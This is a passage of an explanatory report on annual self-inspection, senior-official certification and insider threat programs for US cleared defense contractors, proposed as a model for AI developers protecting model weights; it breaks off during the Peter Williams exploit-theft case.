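# Annual self-inspection and senior-official certification for cleared defense contractors, and its use as a model for AI developers

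## Cleared contractors, their security officials and the origin of the duty

The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) is the US government's program for protecting classified information held by companies, universities and other outside organizations. Each organization must inspect its own security at least once a year, and a senior official must then certify to the government in writing that the inspection took place and that management has acted on the results. The government also sends its own inspectors, but most sites don't get a visit in a given year. Can anyone rely on an organization's signed inspection of its own security? Would the same arrangement work for companies that guard the weights of advanced AI models?

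Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Producing them takes a great deal of computing power and money, but the result is an ordinary computer file. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying for the training and out of the developer's sight, and can train it further until it no longer refuses requests such as help with a cyberattack. The developer cannot recall the copy. The NISP has dealt with a similar problem since 1993, in which a private company holds something that a foreign government wants and some of the people best placed to take it already work there. However, a commercial model's weights are not ordinarily classified, so the program's rules do not cover them, even at a developer that holds a clearance for other work.

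### What a clearance permits, and who oversees it

The program's rules are in its operating manual, the NISPOM, which has been a federal regulation (32 CFR Part 117) since 2021. The eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the government's online text of that regulation, defines a cleared contractor as any industrial, educational, commercial or other body that a responsible agency has found eligible for access to classified information. Holders of government grants and licenses also count. In the rule, "contractor" always means the organization, not its employees. A cleared defense contractor is one that has classified contracts with the Defense Department.

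That finding of eligibility is called a facility clearance, though it applies more to an organization than to a building. It covers information at a stated level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) and below. An organization needs one to perform classified contracts. The clearance alone does not allow anyone to keep classified material on the premises. Some cleared facilities keep none, and their staff do the classified work at a government site or at another contractor's. To have access to classified information, an employee also needs a personal clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know that information.

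The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence share responsibility for security under the program. The Defense Department has by far the largest share. (Since September 2025 it has also been called the Department of War, and recent documents use either name.) Its inspectors work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which the department formed in 2019 from the Defense Security Service and two other offices. DCSA also acts for 35 agencies outside the department. According to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, DCSA covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts and oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities.

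The self-inspection exists largely because of those numbers. DCSA carried out a little over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO, so even if it never reviewed the same facility twice, well over half of the facilities had no government review that year. For them, the self-inspection was probably the only full check of the security program. Still, if a review finds certain weaknesses, DCSA can invalidate or revoke the facility clearance, which leaves a company that depends on classified contracts without business. Contractors must also cooperate with reviews to stay eligible.

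### The officials and their posts

The regulation's *§ 117.7 Procedures* (eCFR) divides the work of inspecting and signing among a small number of posts.

| Official | Who appoints | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Senior management official | The contractor | Has ultimate authority over the facility, answers for its security and signs the yearly certification |
| Facility security officer | The senior management official, in writing | Supervises and directs the security measures; usually leads the self-inspection |
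| Insider threat official | The senior management official, in writing | Sets up and runs the program that gathers and reports signs that someone with authorized access may do harm |
| Information system security manager | The contractor, if it processes classified information on systems at its own site | Oversees the security program for those systems |
| Other key management personnel | Nobody: the contractor lists them and the government agency must agree to the list | Own a majority stake, or can influence the management or the classified work |

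The first three must be US citizens unless circumstances are exceptional. They need clearances at the same level as the facility's, and they also count as key management personnel. The information system security manager needs a clearance only as high as the most sensitive information on the relevant systems, but must be technically competent enough to handle the complexity of those systems. The contractor must tell the government when a new person takes over this post.

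The senior management official is the most important official in the scheme, and must be an employee with enough authority over the facility to order security measures and have them carried out. The regulation requires this person to stay fully informed about the classified work, to make decisions with an understanding of the classified threat reporting, and to remain accountable for the facility rather than delegate that accountability to a lower-level manager. A company therefore cannot have its security department sign the certification instead. The rule seems meant to prevent a familiar failure, in which people know about a weakness but have no budget to fix it, and whoever controls the budget is unaware of the problem.

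Owners and directors are a harder case because many of them have influence over a company but no reason to see its classified information. The agency can require such a person to obtain a clearance, or it can let the company exclude the person through a formal resolution of its governing board. The resolution must state that the person will have no access to the classified information and is not in a position to harm the company's performance of its classified contracts.

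One employee may hold more than one post, depending on the size and complexity of the operation. The senior management official can appoint the same person as facility security officer and insider threat official, and in a small firm can take on both posts. The section gives this permission for these three officials but has no matching sentence for the information system security manager. If different people hold the two posts, the facility security officer must still be an integral member of the insider threat program. A corporate family may also run a single insider threat program under one official, provided that each cleared company appoints that person separately and that the official gives the government a plan for carrying out the program across the family. DCSA (2026), a letter to contractors on insider threat programs, treats separate appointment letters as optional.

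Allowing one person to hold several posts affects how far the certification can be trusted. In an engineering firm of twenty people, the owner may be senior management official, facility security officer and insider threat official at once, and so runs the security program, inspects it and certifies it. The other key management personnel must be told the results, but the rule does not require a second person in the firm to check the inspection. A large company has more separation between the inspector and the signatory, but the executive who signs may know little beyond what the facility security officer reports, and the executive appointed that officer. It is not obvious which arrangement is worse. In either case, the regulation does not require anyone independent of the company to review the inspection before the certification is submitted.

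### From a manual to a regulation

Theft from contractors is much older than the program. Michael Thomas, director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees policy on classified information, describes one Cold War case in ISOO's *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* (2026). Emerson Radio had a contract to make the proximity fuse, which sets off a shell or missile near its target without a direct hit. Julius Rosenberg, who had authorized access to the building as an inspector for the Army's Signal Corps, stole the technology and passed it to the Soviet Union. According to Thomas, a Soviet missile with such a fuse brought down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960.

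For decades each federal agency ran its own security program for its contractors. Executive Order 12829, which President George H. W. Bush issued in January 1993, replaced these with a single program, partly to spare companies from overlapping rules. The order left the details to an operating manual, to be issued by the Secretary of Defense. For years that manual required contractors to conduct a formal self-inspection "at intervals consistent with risk management principles," which left the timing to judgment, and it did not require any executive to vouch for the outcome.

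That changed on May 18, 2016, when the Defense Department published Change 2 to the manual. Change 2 required contractors to set up insider threat programs, and it added a formal written report and a yearly certification by a senior management official to the self-inspection. In its December newsletter, the Defense Security Service told facility security officers that from January 2017 contractors had to complete the certification in the agency's electronic system for facility clearances, where the function would open on January 3 (DSS, 2016). Contractors also had to have their self-inspection reports ready for the agency's assessments.

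Before Change 2, the self-inspection was mainly a tool for the company's own use, and a company that did it badly or late had not told the government anything false. After Change 2, an executive had to make a statement to the government every year. That statement could turn out to be wrong, and the agency could ask for the report behind it. The insider threat requirement came in at the same time, so the executive's statement covered the new insider threat program from the start.

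In December 2020 the Defense Department published the manual as a regulation, which changed its legal form more than the duty. The regulation took effect on February 24, 2021 and gave contractors six months to comply. An amendment in August 2021 gave contractors under the Defense Department more time to begin reporting foreign travel but did not change the self-inspection requirement. The current text keeps the old phrase about risk management and adds a minimum frequency, requiring contractors to inspect themselves "at least annually and at intervals consistent with risk management principles." A facility with more at stake should therefore inspect itself more than once a year, though the rule does not specify how often or which facilities.

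Before the move to the regulation, the agency had sent contractors many letters interpreting the old manual, whose paragraph numbers don't match the regulation's. In December 2025, DCSA was reportedly withdrawing letters tied to that manual. Older handbooks and training slides that rely on those letters are therefore a poor guide to what the agency now expects. Its 2026 letter on insider threat programs cites the regulation's paragraphs.

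### NISP 2.0

The rules may change again. Proposals go through the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee, which the 1993 order created and Thomas chairs. The committee can only make recommendations, but it gives cleared contractors a formal voice in the rules under which they inspect themselves, because it has eight members from industry alongside 16 from government agencies, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC)*.

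In May 2025 ISOO (2025) announced that it would collect ideas for reform and report them to the President. At the committee's meeting on March 18, 2026, the industry spokesperson, Isaiah Rivers, called the effort "NISP 2.0" and said the existing program was probably a little outdated. Charles Sowell, who leads the industry members' policy group, described a plan to review the whole program using AI. Human experts would check the AI's work, and the suggestions could range from minor changes to an entirely new program. Sowell expected to have them ready in three and a half to four months, or sometime in July 2026. ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the Defense Department's representative welcomed the idea and said the department's manual for the program was about to go out for a month of review.

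Neither Rivers nor Sowell singled out the self-inspection or the certification for change. According to the same minutes, contractors have been able since January 2026 to approve their own open storage areas, rooms where classified material may stay out of a safe, as long as they follow DCSA's procedures. This suggests a move toward giving contractors more responsibility. They now make this decision as well as inspecting themselves, so it matters more that their judgments about themselves are reliable.

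As of July 2026 the regulation still required the self-inspection and certification described here, and there has been little sign of change since. The committee met again on September 2. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports on that meeting but does not mention NISP 2.0. It covers the automated checks that now run on about 948,000 cleared industry employees, whose unresolved alerts have kept some people from starting new jobs. *Got It Covered?* (Friedman, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate draft rule that would make companies disclose foreign ownership, and limit its influence, on unclassified defense contracts above $5 million. Until now these requirements have applied mainly to companies with facility clearances. The draft would amend the department's procurement rules, not the NISPOM, so the certification would stay the same.

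## Carrying out the yearly self-inspection

The regulation covers the self-inspection in a few sentences. Most of the procedure comes from DCSA's *Self-Inspection Handbook for NISP Contractors* (2021), an interactive form with 234 questions and advice on preparing for the inspection, interviewing staff and following up. A banner on the handbook states that its contents do not have the force of law. A company can use a different method as long as it covers everything in the rule.

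That minimum is in § 117.7(h)(2)(i) of the eCFR text. Every self-inspection must review:

- the classified activity
- the classified information
- the classified information systems
- the conditions of the overall security program
- the insider threat program

Contractors whose staff make derivative classification decisions (explained below) must also review samples of those decisions. Management must support the inspection and any fixes that follow. The inspection must have "sufficient scope, depth, and frequency", but the paragraph does not define those terms.

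The handbook's procedure gives "scope" and "depth" a practical meaning. Scope is which checklists apply to the facility and which people, places and records the inspector examines. Depth is how far the inspector goes to establish each answer. For example, an inspector can ask an employee whether the safes get locked at night, read a month of end-of-day check sheets, or come back in the evening and try the handles. A facility security officer who answers all 234 questions from memory in an afternoon covers a broad scope with almost no depth.

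| Step | What the regulation requires | What DCSA advises |
|---|---|---|
| Set the date | At least one inspection a year, more often if the risk warrants it | Do the research first, then brief managers and announce the inspection |
| Choose inspectors | No rule on who inspects the facility as a whole | The advice assumes the facility security officer |
| Gather records | No list of records | Past government reviews, contract forms, clearance records, press releases |
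| Work through the areas | The five areas above | The checklists that fit the facility |
| Interview staff | No rule on interviews | Cleared and uncleared staff, with demonstrations |
| Test controls | A review of classified systems, with no named tests | Spot checks of documents, safes, alarms and computers |
| Sample documents | Samples that represent the derivative classification decisions | Questions on markings, sources and training |
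| Record findings | A formal report of the findings and how the company resolved them | A log with an entry for every "No" |

### Setting the date

"Annually" could mean every twelve months or once in each calendar year. In practice, the general rule is once per calendar year, which allows gaps of almost two years. A facility that inspects itself on January 2, 2024 and again on December 30, 2025 has complied, even though the inspections are 728 days apart. It could then inspect again three days later, on January 2, 2026, and not again until the end of 2027. That would make four inspections in four years, but two of them would be nearly duplicates.

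DCSA could object to this schedule under the rule's phrase about risk management, but the phrase sets no number of days, so the objection would rest on judgment. The Department of Commerce has a stricter rule for reviews of its own facilities that hold classified information. Each review must fall within the fiscal year, between 180 and 365 days after the previous one, which rules out both the two-year gap and the three-day gap.

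Classified computer systems have a stricter deadline. Under § 117.18 in the eCFR, the information system security manager must verify that self-inspections of those systems take place at least every 12 months. If the facility in the example had such systems and inspected them only on those two dates, it would have been overdue from January 2025. A newly cleared facility has 12 months to complete its first self-inspection, so a company cleared in November doesn't have to finish one by the end of the year. Most companies would probably find it simplest to inspect everything every 12 months.

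DCSA suggests researching the facility's classified work and the current threats to its technology before setting a date. The facility security officer then meets senior managers to get their support, tells program and department managers what help the inspection will need, and announces the inspection to employees. The announcement lets employees get the right records ready, but it also gives them time to tidy up, so an inspector who wants to see an ordinary working day should keep a few checks unannounced.

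### Choosing who inspects

The handbook is written for the facility security officer (FSO), and some of its questions are awkward for the FSO to answer. On the first checklist, the FSO answers whether the senior management official, who appointed the FSO, is fully informed about the classified work and has kept accountability for the facility. A later question is whether "you, as the FSO" have completed the required training.

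There are still good reasons to have the officer carry out the inspection, because the officer already has the necessary access, knows where the records are and adds no cost. Honest error may be a larger risk than dishonesty. An officer who has misread a rule and written a wrong procedure will rely on the same misreading when checking the procedure, and so will miss the mistake.

A colleague from another site of the same company did not write the local procedures and has less reason to defend them. The colleague must still have the right clearance and a need to know for any classified material the inspection involves. The two sites may use the same templates and so make the same mistakes, and officers who inspect each other every year may become lenient. A hired consultant has probably seen more programs and is less likely to share the company's habits. But the company chooses and pays the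 consultant, who may want to be hired again. Consultants with security duties must also complete security training for those duties.

I expect most facilities would do best to have the officer lead the inspection and someone else check the work the officer does personally, such as clearance records, briefings and visit requests.

A small firm without a second site could ask a cleared engineer or contracts manager to recheck a few dozen items. The Defense Security Service's old template letter, *Self-Inspection Certification*, had a space for the names of the people who conducted the inspection, so the agency could at least see whether officers had inspected their own work. The current regulation does not include those names in what the senior management official must certify.

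### Records and checklists

The records to gather include the results of the last government review, the company's classification guides and the contract security classification specification (DD Form 254) for each classified contract. The form shows whether the contract covers work at the facility and at what classification level. DCSA also recommends reading the company's website and recent press releases. These can show whether the company has used its clearance in advertising, which the checklists treat as a failure, or has published information about a classified contract without approval.

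Comparing records from different departments is often more useful than reading each on its own. If a name appears in the government's clearance database but not on the payroll, that person may have left without a debriefing. They may also still have a computer account or know the combination to a safe.

The handbook has 18 statements about the facility's work and business practices, and the officer ticks those that apply. The form uses these answers to select the checklists. Eight of them, with 88 questions in all, apply to every cleared company. Another 13, with 74 questions, apply to facilities that must safeguard classified material. The remaining 72 questions cover special cases, including 20 on classified computer systems and 31 on international work. A facility that keeps no classified material on site may have fewer than 100 questions to answer.

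Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss, because an officer who leaves an applicable statement unticked skips a whole checklist without any "No" answer to reveal the mistake. For example, a company that has started storing classified material since its last inspection needs the safeguarding checklists for the first time, and would skip them if the officer copied last year's ticks. The officer should check the ticks against the contract forms instead.

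Each question takes a "Yes," "No" or "N/A," with space for notes on how the company meets the requirement. Anyone could check the answers to some questions, such as whether a safe is locked when no authorized person is watching it. Others call for an opinion, such as whether the company keeps classified visits "to a minimum." One question asks whether the written security procedures are current, available to employees and adequate, so a single "Yes" has to cover all three. The officer also rates each area on two five-point scales, one for the program's design and one for its results. The top rating on both is "superb benchmark program." These ratings are mostly useful for comparing one year with the next, because the officer is rating their own program.

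The 2021 edition also needs checking against the current regulation. It cites § 117.7(g)(2)(ii) for the duty to write a report, but that duty is now in § 117.7(h)(2)(ii). Several of its notes rely on letters from 2006 to 2013 about the old manual.

### Interviewing cleared and uncleared staff

DCSA suggests interviewing key management personnel and program managers, as well as the receptionist and staff in sales, human resources, contracts and the mail room. Many of these staff may never handle classified information, but they can still know about security failures. The receptionist sees whether visitors show identification, and mail room staff may have opened a package that only a cleared employee should have received.

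The suggested questions for cleared staff cover what they know and what they have done. An inspector might ask when they last had access to classified information, who else can open their safe and whether anyone has ever approached them for classified information. The inspector can check many of the answers against records. If an employee describes a suspicious approach that the company never reported, the inspector has found a failure that the paperwork alone would not have revealed.

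Uncleared staff get a shorter list of questions about how they would recognize classified information, what they would do if they found some unprotected, and whether they have ever overheard it or come to possess it. A wrong answer to either of the first two suggests a gap in training, but a "yes" to the last is more serious because the information may already have reached someone who should not have it.

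DCSA recommends asking open questions, avoiding leading ones, and having people show how they do a task, such as preparing a classified package for shipment. A demonstration reveals when an employee can recite the procedure but doesn't follow it.

Interviews are probably better at finding employees who don't know the rules than employees who are hiding violations. The handbook also includes a check that the company has a graduated scale of discipline for security violations, so an employee who admits to one may be punished for it, and the interviewer may be the officer who would report it. The regulation does not set a number of interviews. Choosing names at random from the list of cleared employees would at least stop managers from putting forward their most careful people.

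### Testing physical and computer controls

At a facility that stores classified material, the inspector examines safes, locks, alarms, copiers and shredders, as well as their paperwork. The questions on alarms cover whether staff switch them on immediately at the close of business, whether the people who monitor them have Secret clearances, and whether response teams arrive within the set time. The inspector can answer some of these questions from alarm records, but an arranged after-hours test, in which the inspector sets off the alarm and times the response, is stronger evidence.

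Facilities with Top Secret material must keep records of it and inventory it every year. An inspector can test for missing documents by picking entries in the register and looking for the documents, and for unrecorded documents by picking documents in the safe and looking for their entries. The inspector should also check copiers, because one with a memory may keep an image of a classified page and may need approval as a computer system.

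The information system security manager may assign a security officer for classified computers. Under the eCFR text, that officer conducts the self-inspections and confirms to the manager that staff have corrected any problems. This partly separates the person who inspects from the person who oversees the program, although the manager decides whether to assign an officer and whom to assign.

The 20 questions on these systems cover whether the government has authorized each system, whether someone analyzes the audit logs every week, whether users have only the privileges they need, and whether the diagrams and equipment lists match what is in use. An inspector can check the equipment list by walking through the room with it. DCSA describes its computer questions as a high-level confirmation that does not replace continuous monitoring of individual controls. A "Yes" to all 20 means that the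 monitoring program seems to exist and work, which is weaker than finding that every control works.

The inspection must also cover the insider threat program, as DCSA's *ISL 2026-01* (2026) confirms, and that program needs tests of its own.

### Sampling classification decisions

Only an authorized government official can make the initial decision to classify information. Contractor employees make derivative classification decisions, meaning they put already classified information into new material and mark that material to match. Suppose an engineer writing a test report takes a radar's range from a Secret document. The report must carry the marking that applies to that figure, along with the engineer's name and position (or a personal identifier), the company's name and the source. If the engineer uses two sources with different declassification dates, the report takes the later date.

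If the engineer leaves off the classification marking, colleagues may send the report over an ordinary network. Marking too much as classified may keep the information from people who need it.

The inspector first has to decide which documents to sample from. Emails with classified text in the body count as derivative classification but are easy to forget. The Department of Commerce expressly includes emails and presentations in its samples. Plain copies of classified documents don't count, nor do emails whose only classified content is an attachment. Including them would add items in which nobody made a classification decision.

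For each document, the inspector compares the markings with the sources and classification guide, then checks the author's training record. Employees who make marking decisions need training at least every two years, and the company must suspend the authority of anyone who misses it. The inspector can therefore find a failure even in a correctly marked report, if its author was overdue for training when marking it.

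The regulation calls for samples "representing" the contractor's decisions but sets no sample size. eCFR's *Self-Inspections*, the parallel rule for federal agencies, likewise calls for regular reviews of representative samples. A larger sample is more likely to reveal errors. If 5% of documents are wrongly marked, the chance that all *n* randomly chosen documents are correct is 0.95^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.95^*n*.

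| Documents sampled | Chance of at least one error if 5% are wrong | Chance if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% |
| 299 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A sample of 20 would miss the problem more than a third of the time. Finding no errors in a sample of 20 is also weak evidence that the error rate is low. Even if 14% of the documents were wrong, about 5% of samples that size would contain no errors.

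These figures hold only if the inspector recognizes every error. If the inspector notices only half of them, the chance of finding one in a sample of 20 falls from 64% to about 40%. This is another reason to have someone other than the facility security officer read the sample, particularly if the officer taught the documents' writers how to mark them.

The formula also assumes a random sample from a large collection. In a small collection, the chance of finding an error is higher. If a firm has 40 documents and two are wrong, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of the two about 76% of the time, though a firm with so few documents could read them all. A sample that isn't random can miss every error, however large it is, if all the errors come from one program and the inspector takes documents only from the others.

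### Recording the findings

The handbook's log can create an entry for each "No" in the checklists, with space for the finding, the relevant paragraph of the regulation and the resolution. The inspector manually adds problems found in interviews or tests. A useful entry is specific enough for a manager to fix the problem and for next year's inspector to check it, such as "Combination to safe 3 not changed after an employee with access left in June" rather than "safe procedures need attention."

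According to DCSA's instructions, if an answer changes from "No" to "Yes" and the officer updates the log, the form deletes the open finding unless the officer has first marked it "Closed." An officer who fixes a problem during the inspection and then corrects the checklist may therefore delete the only record of the problem. The regulation requires the formal report to describe the findings and how the company resolved them, so the officer should save a dated copy of the original answers.

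The findings should also reach employees through yearly refresher training, which the eCFR text says should address problems from the contractor's own reviews. For example, if six interviewees could not explain how to report a suspicious contact, the next training session should cover how to do so.

### One yearly exercise or rolling checks

The regulation requires contractors to review their security programs "on a continuing basis" and to conduct the formal inspection. Companies can still choose how much of the work to do at one time and how much to spread over the year.

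Rolling checks find problems sooner. If an employee leaves in February and the company inspects only in December, an old computer account could stay open for ten months. A monthly check would probably catch it within weeks. Spreading the work also makes larger samples practical. Checking five documents a month covers 60 a year, just above the 59 needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error when 5% of documents have one. Monthly checks are also harder to tidy up for than a yearly one.

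A single exercise lets one team see the whole program at once. DCSA advises inspectors to treat the checklists as connected. For example, a departed employee's clearance record, safe combination and computer account fall under different checklists, and three people who check them in different months may each see only a small lapse. The 2013 edition of the *Self-Inspection Handbook for NISP Contractors* included a separate process for inspecting a specific program, which is another way to see such connections.

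A sensible approach is to run checks and document samples through the year, then hold a shorter formal inspection that combines the results and tests whether earlier fixes have lasted. Relying on rolling checks alone is risky because a company could end the year with twelve partial checks and no formal inspection to certify.

### How a poor inspection shows in the record

Many failures leave traces that a reviewer can find without repeating the inspection. The likely ones follow from the requirements above.

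| Failure | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| The company missed a year or a 12-month deadline | No report for that calendar year, or computer inspections more than 12 months apart |
| The inspection left out a required area | "N/A" for classified computers although a contract form calls for them, or nothing on the insider threat program |
| The inspector relied on memory | "Yes" throughout, with empty notes and no names, dates or document numbers |
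| The inspector reused last year's answers | Identical wording, or references to employees who have left |
| The document sample was missing or unrepresentative | No list of sampled documents, or all of them from one author or program |
| The company did not fix what it found | Findings with no resolution, or the same finding year after year |
| Management did not take part | No record of a briefing, or repairs still waiting for money |

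A report with no findings is the hardest to interpret, because it could come from an excellent program or from an inspector who barely looked. The inspector's notes are usually the best clue, since someone who checked 59 documents and tried every safe can list them.

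## Running the insider threat program and inspecting it

Most checks in a self-inspection look for people who broke a rule through carelessness or ignorance. The insider threat program looks for people who use their authorized access to steal classified information, which is harder because locks don't stop them. The company's best chance of catching them is to notice when several small oddities, each known to a different department, involve the same employee.

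The eCFR text defines an insider as one of the contractor's cleared personnel with authorized access to any government or contractor resource, including people, buildings and networks. An insider threat is the potential for such a person to use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly," to harm national security. The program therefore covers both a spy and an engineer whom a foreign agent tricks into opening an infected file. Harm to the company's own information counts only if it affects the duty to protect classified information, so theft of an ordinary commercial design may fall outside the definition.

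### Where the requirement came from

Federal agencies had to set up these programs first. In 2011, Executive Order 13587 required programs to deter, detect and mitigate insider threats, according to *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), a set of security controls from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). A 2012 White House memorandum then required agencies to monitor and audit what people do on classified networks.

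On September 16, 2013, Aaron Alexis, a contractor's employee with a Secret clearance, shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. DCSA's web page *Insider Threat* describes Change 2 and its accompanying guidance letter as a response to the shooting. That origin helps explain why the programs look at an employee's behavior as well as at missing files.

Edward Snowden leaked National Security Agency documents in the same year. An article in the National Law Review attributed much of the push for the contractor rule to large thefts of classified data such as his. The timing makes that plausible, but it is a commentator's view, and DCSA names only the shooting.

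The government took on corresponding duties in 2018, when the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program* (2018) added insider threat standards to the directive that governs agencies' role in the program. The eCFR text on oversight requires agencies to verify that each contractor has appointed an insider threat official, give contractors access to relevant data and a means of reporting, and advise them on training.

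### The parts of the program

The central duty is to "gather, integrate, and report relevant and available information" that points to a potential or actual insider threat. Integration is the hard part because different offices hold the information. Human resources knows who has resigned, the security office knows who has reported foreign travel, and the IT staff can see who copied what. The insider threat official has to combine these facts before a resigning employee leaves.

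The Defense Security Service's *Industrial Security Letter 2016-02* (2016) gives the fullest description of how the parts of an insider threat program should fit together, though it is now of historical interest because it interprets the old manual. It required every contractor to have a written plan, endorsed by the insider threat official, by November 30, 2016. The plan had to describe how the company would gather information from departments such as human resources, security, computer security and legal, and how those departments would share it. Each contractor certified to the agency that its plan was current and in use.

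The current § 117.7 expressly requires a written plan only from a corporate family that shares one program, although DCSA can require written procedures from any contractor. Even so, a program would be hard to inspect if no one had written it down.

#### What the company reports

The 2016 letter tied reports to the 13 adjudicative guidelines, the government's criteria for deciding who may hold a clearance. They cover:

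- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- sexual behavior, personal conduct and criminal conduct
- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, use of information technology and outside activities

Under § 117.8 of the eCFR text, the company reports adverse information about cleared employees. The government, not the company, weighs that information and decides whether an employee meets the guidelines. Adverse information includes anything that reflects badly on an employee's integrity or suggests that the employee may be less able to protect classified information. The duty to report continues after the employee leaves.

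Contractors may not base a report on "rumor or innuendo," but the insider threat official can still look into such claims. If a colleague says that an engineer has gambling debts, for example, the official can check whether any company records support the claim, but the remark alone does not justify a report.

The company must promptly report signs of actual, probable or possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversive activities to the nearest FBI field office. It can telephone first but must follow up in writing, and it must notify DCSA and send DCSA a copy of the report. It must also track employees' security violations to spot patterns, since someone who leaves a safe open four times in a year may be careless or may be doing it on purpose.

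#### Monitoring

Change 2 required contractors to use tools that monitor activity on classified systems for signs of an insider threat, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Department of Defense Adds New Requirements* (2016). Change 2 also made users of those networks subject to monitoring. The current rules for classified systems are in § 117.18.

Many contractors have no classified system to monitor. According to the ISOO minutes, a DCSA official told the industrial security program's advisory committee in March 2026 that there were about 4,550 active classified systems. DCSA oversees more than 12,500 facilities, so even if no facility had more than one system, over 60 percent would have none, though systems that span several sites would lower that share. At a company whose staff do all their classified work at a government site, the insider threat program depends mostly on personnel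 records and on people reporting concerns.

#### Training

Section 117.12 covers training. As Crowell & Moring described the requirement in 2016, the people who run the program had to learn counterintelligence and security fundamentals, how to respond to a suspected threat, the law on collecting and using personal records, and the privacy and civil liberties rules. The 2016 letter gave new program staff 30 days to complete this training. All cleared employees needed a different course before they first saw classified information and every year afterward. It covered how adversaries recruit insiders and how to recognize and report warning signs, and the letter required certificates or other proof of attendance.

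In March 2026, Christopher Stolkey, who leads the industry members' insider threat group, announced a one-hour alternative to DCSA's five-hour course. DCSA has approved it, and the National Classification Management Society, a professional body for security staff, hosts it. A busy engineer turned security officer is more likely to finish a one-hour course. But if program staff use it to cover their four subjects, each subject gets about fifteen minutes, which seems short for the law on employee records.

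### One case from first signal to report

Suppose a company of 300 people builds radar components and runs a classified network at its own site. On Monday, a computer security officer reviews the previous week's logs. One engineer's account copied 1,900 files between 11 p.m. and 2 a.m. on three nights. It normally copies about 40 a week. Half of the 1,900 files belong to a project the engineer does not work on.

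The copying may still have an innocent explanation, such as a deadline or a badly written backup script. The officer saves the log extract and sends it to the insider threat official that day.

The official asks human resources about the engineer and learns that the engineer resigned ten days ago and will leave on Friday. Human resources had told payroll and the help desk but nobody in the insider threat program. Badge records show that the engineer was in the building on all three nights. The engineer's supervisor knows of no deadline that would explain the copying.

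A colleague then mentions that the engineer spent a week abroad in January. Cleared employees must report foreign travel, but the security office has no report from the engineer. The colleague may be mistaken, so the official checks the leave records, which show a week off. The engineer's company phone bill also shows roaming charges from another country that week.

Together, these facts suggest possible espionage, which is enough to require a report to the FBI. They do not prove theft, since plenty of honest people work late, change jobs or forget to report a trip. The official and the company's lawyer call the field office on Tuesday, before anyone confronts the engineer, because a clumsy question could lead the engineer to destroy evidence. The company cannot let the copying continue while it waits for advice, so it also blocks the account from copying files. It sends the written report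 on Wednesday, with a copy to DCSA.

The company must also start a preliminary inquiry into whether it has lost classified information, and the case stays open after the engineer leaves on Friday. If the inquiry confirms a loss, the company sends DCSA an initial report and later a final report that explains what it has done to prevent another loss and what discipline it imposed.

| Step | Records that should exist | Sign of a paper program |
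|---|---|---|
| Computer staff notice the copying | Log extract, reviewer's name and date of review | The system keeps logs, but nobody can show that they read them |
| They tell the insider threat official | Dated referral | The reviewer remembers mentioning it to someone |
| The official asks other departments | Requests and dated replies | The official learns of the resignation at the farewell lunch |
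| The official checks the travel | Leave record, phone bill and list of travel reports | The file contains only the colleague's remark |
| The company decides what to do | Names of those who decided, the innocent explanations they considered and their reasons | No note, or a decision by the engineer's friend |
| The company reports | FBI report, copy to DCSA and dates of both | A report dated after the self-inspection was announced |
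| The company follows up | Inquiry findings, final report and date access ended | "Employee left, no further action" |

### Testing the program in a self-inspection

A paper program can do well on a checklist because the inspector can answer "Yes" to questions about its appointed official, plan, training certificates and monitoring software. In the radar example, the company could have had all four and still let the engineer leave on Friday with the files, because human resources did not tell the official about the resignation.

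The inspector should trace a few real cases from the first signal to the outcome and check the dates. The official can cover the employees' names, since the inspector doesn't usually need them. If there have been no cases, the inspector can take the last ten cleared employees who left and ask when the official learned that each was leaving. If the official didn't know an employee was leaving, the official can't have put together what human resources, security and the computer staff knew about that person.

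Another test is to stage suspicious activity. With the agreement of management and the lawyers, the computer staff could have a test account copy many harmless files late at night, and the inspector could time how long the alert takes to reach the official. Passing this test shows only that the program can catch crude behavior, because a patient thief who copies five files a day would not set off the same alert.

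A year with no alerts may be normal in a firm of twenty people, but in a company with thousands of people on classified networks, it probably means that the software's thresholds are too high or that nobody is reading the output. Hundreds of alerts with no referrals to the official would also be a bad sign.

The Defense Security Service promised in 2016 to consider a facility's size and complexity when judging its insider threat program, and a small firm does not need a team of analysts. But if the owner is also the insider threat official and the inspector, someone else should at least ask what happens when the owner comes under suspicion.

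### Peter Williams and the Trenchant leak inquiry

That question mattered at Trenchant, a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris that makes exploits, tools that use software flaws to break into phones and computers. Peter Williams, an Australian national, was its general manager when he admitted stealing from it.

According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, Williams stole at least eight exploit components over three years. His employer meant to sell them only to the US government and select allies. Williams sold them to a Russian broker that advertises to customers including the Russian government. The announcement does not name the employer, but an FBI official quoted in it described the company as a "cleared defense contractor."

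The thefts began in April 2022, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia (*Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). Williams signed contracts worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, including payments for follow-on support, and received $1.3 million. He continued the dealings after he knew the FBI was investigating and its agents had interviewed him.

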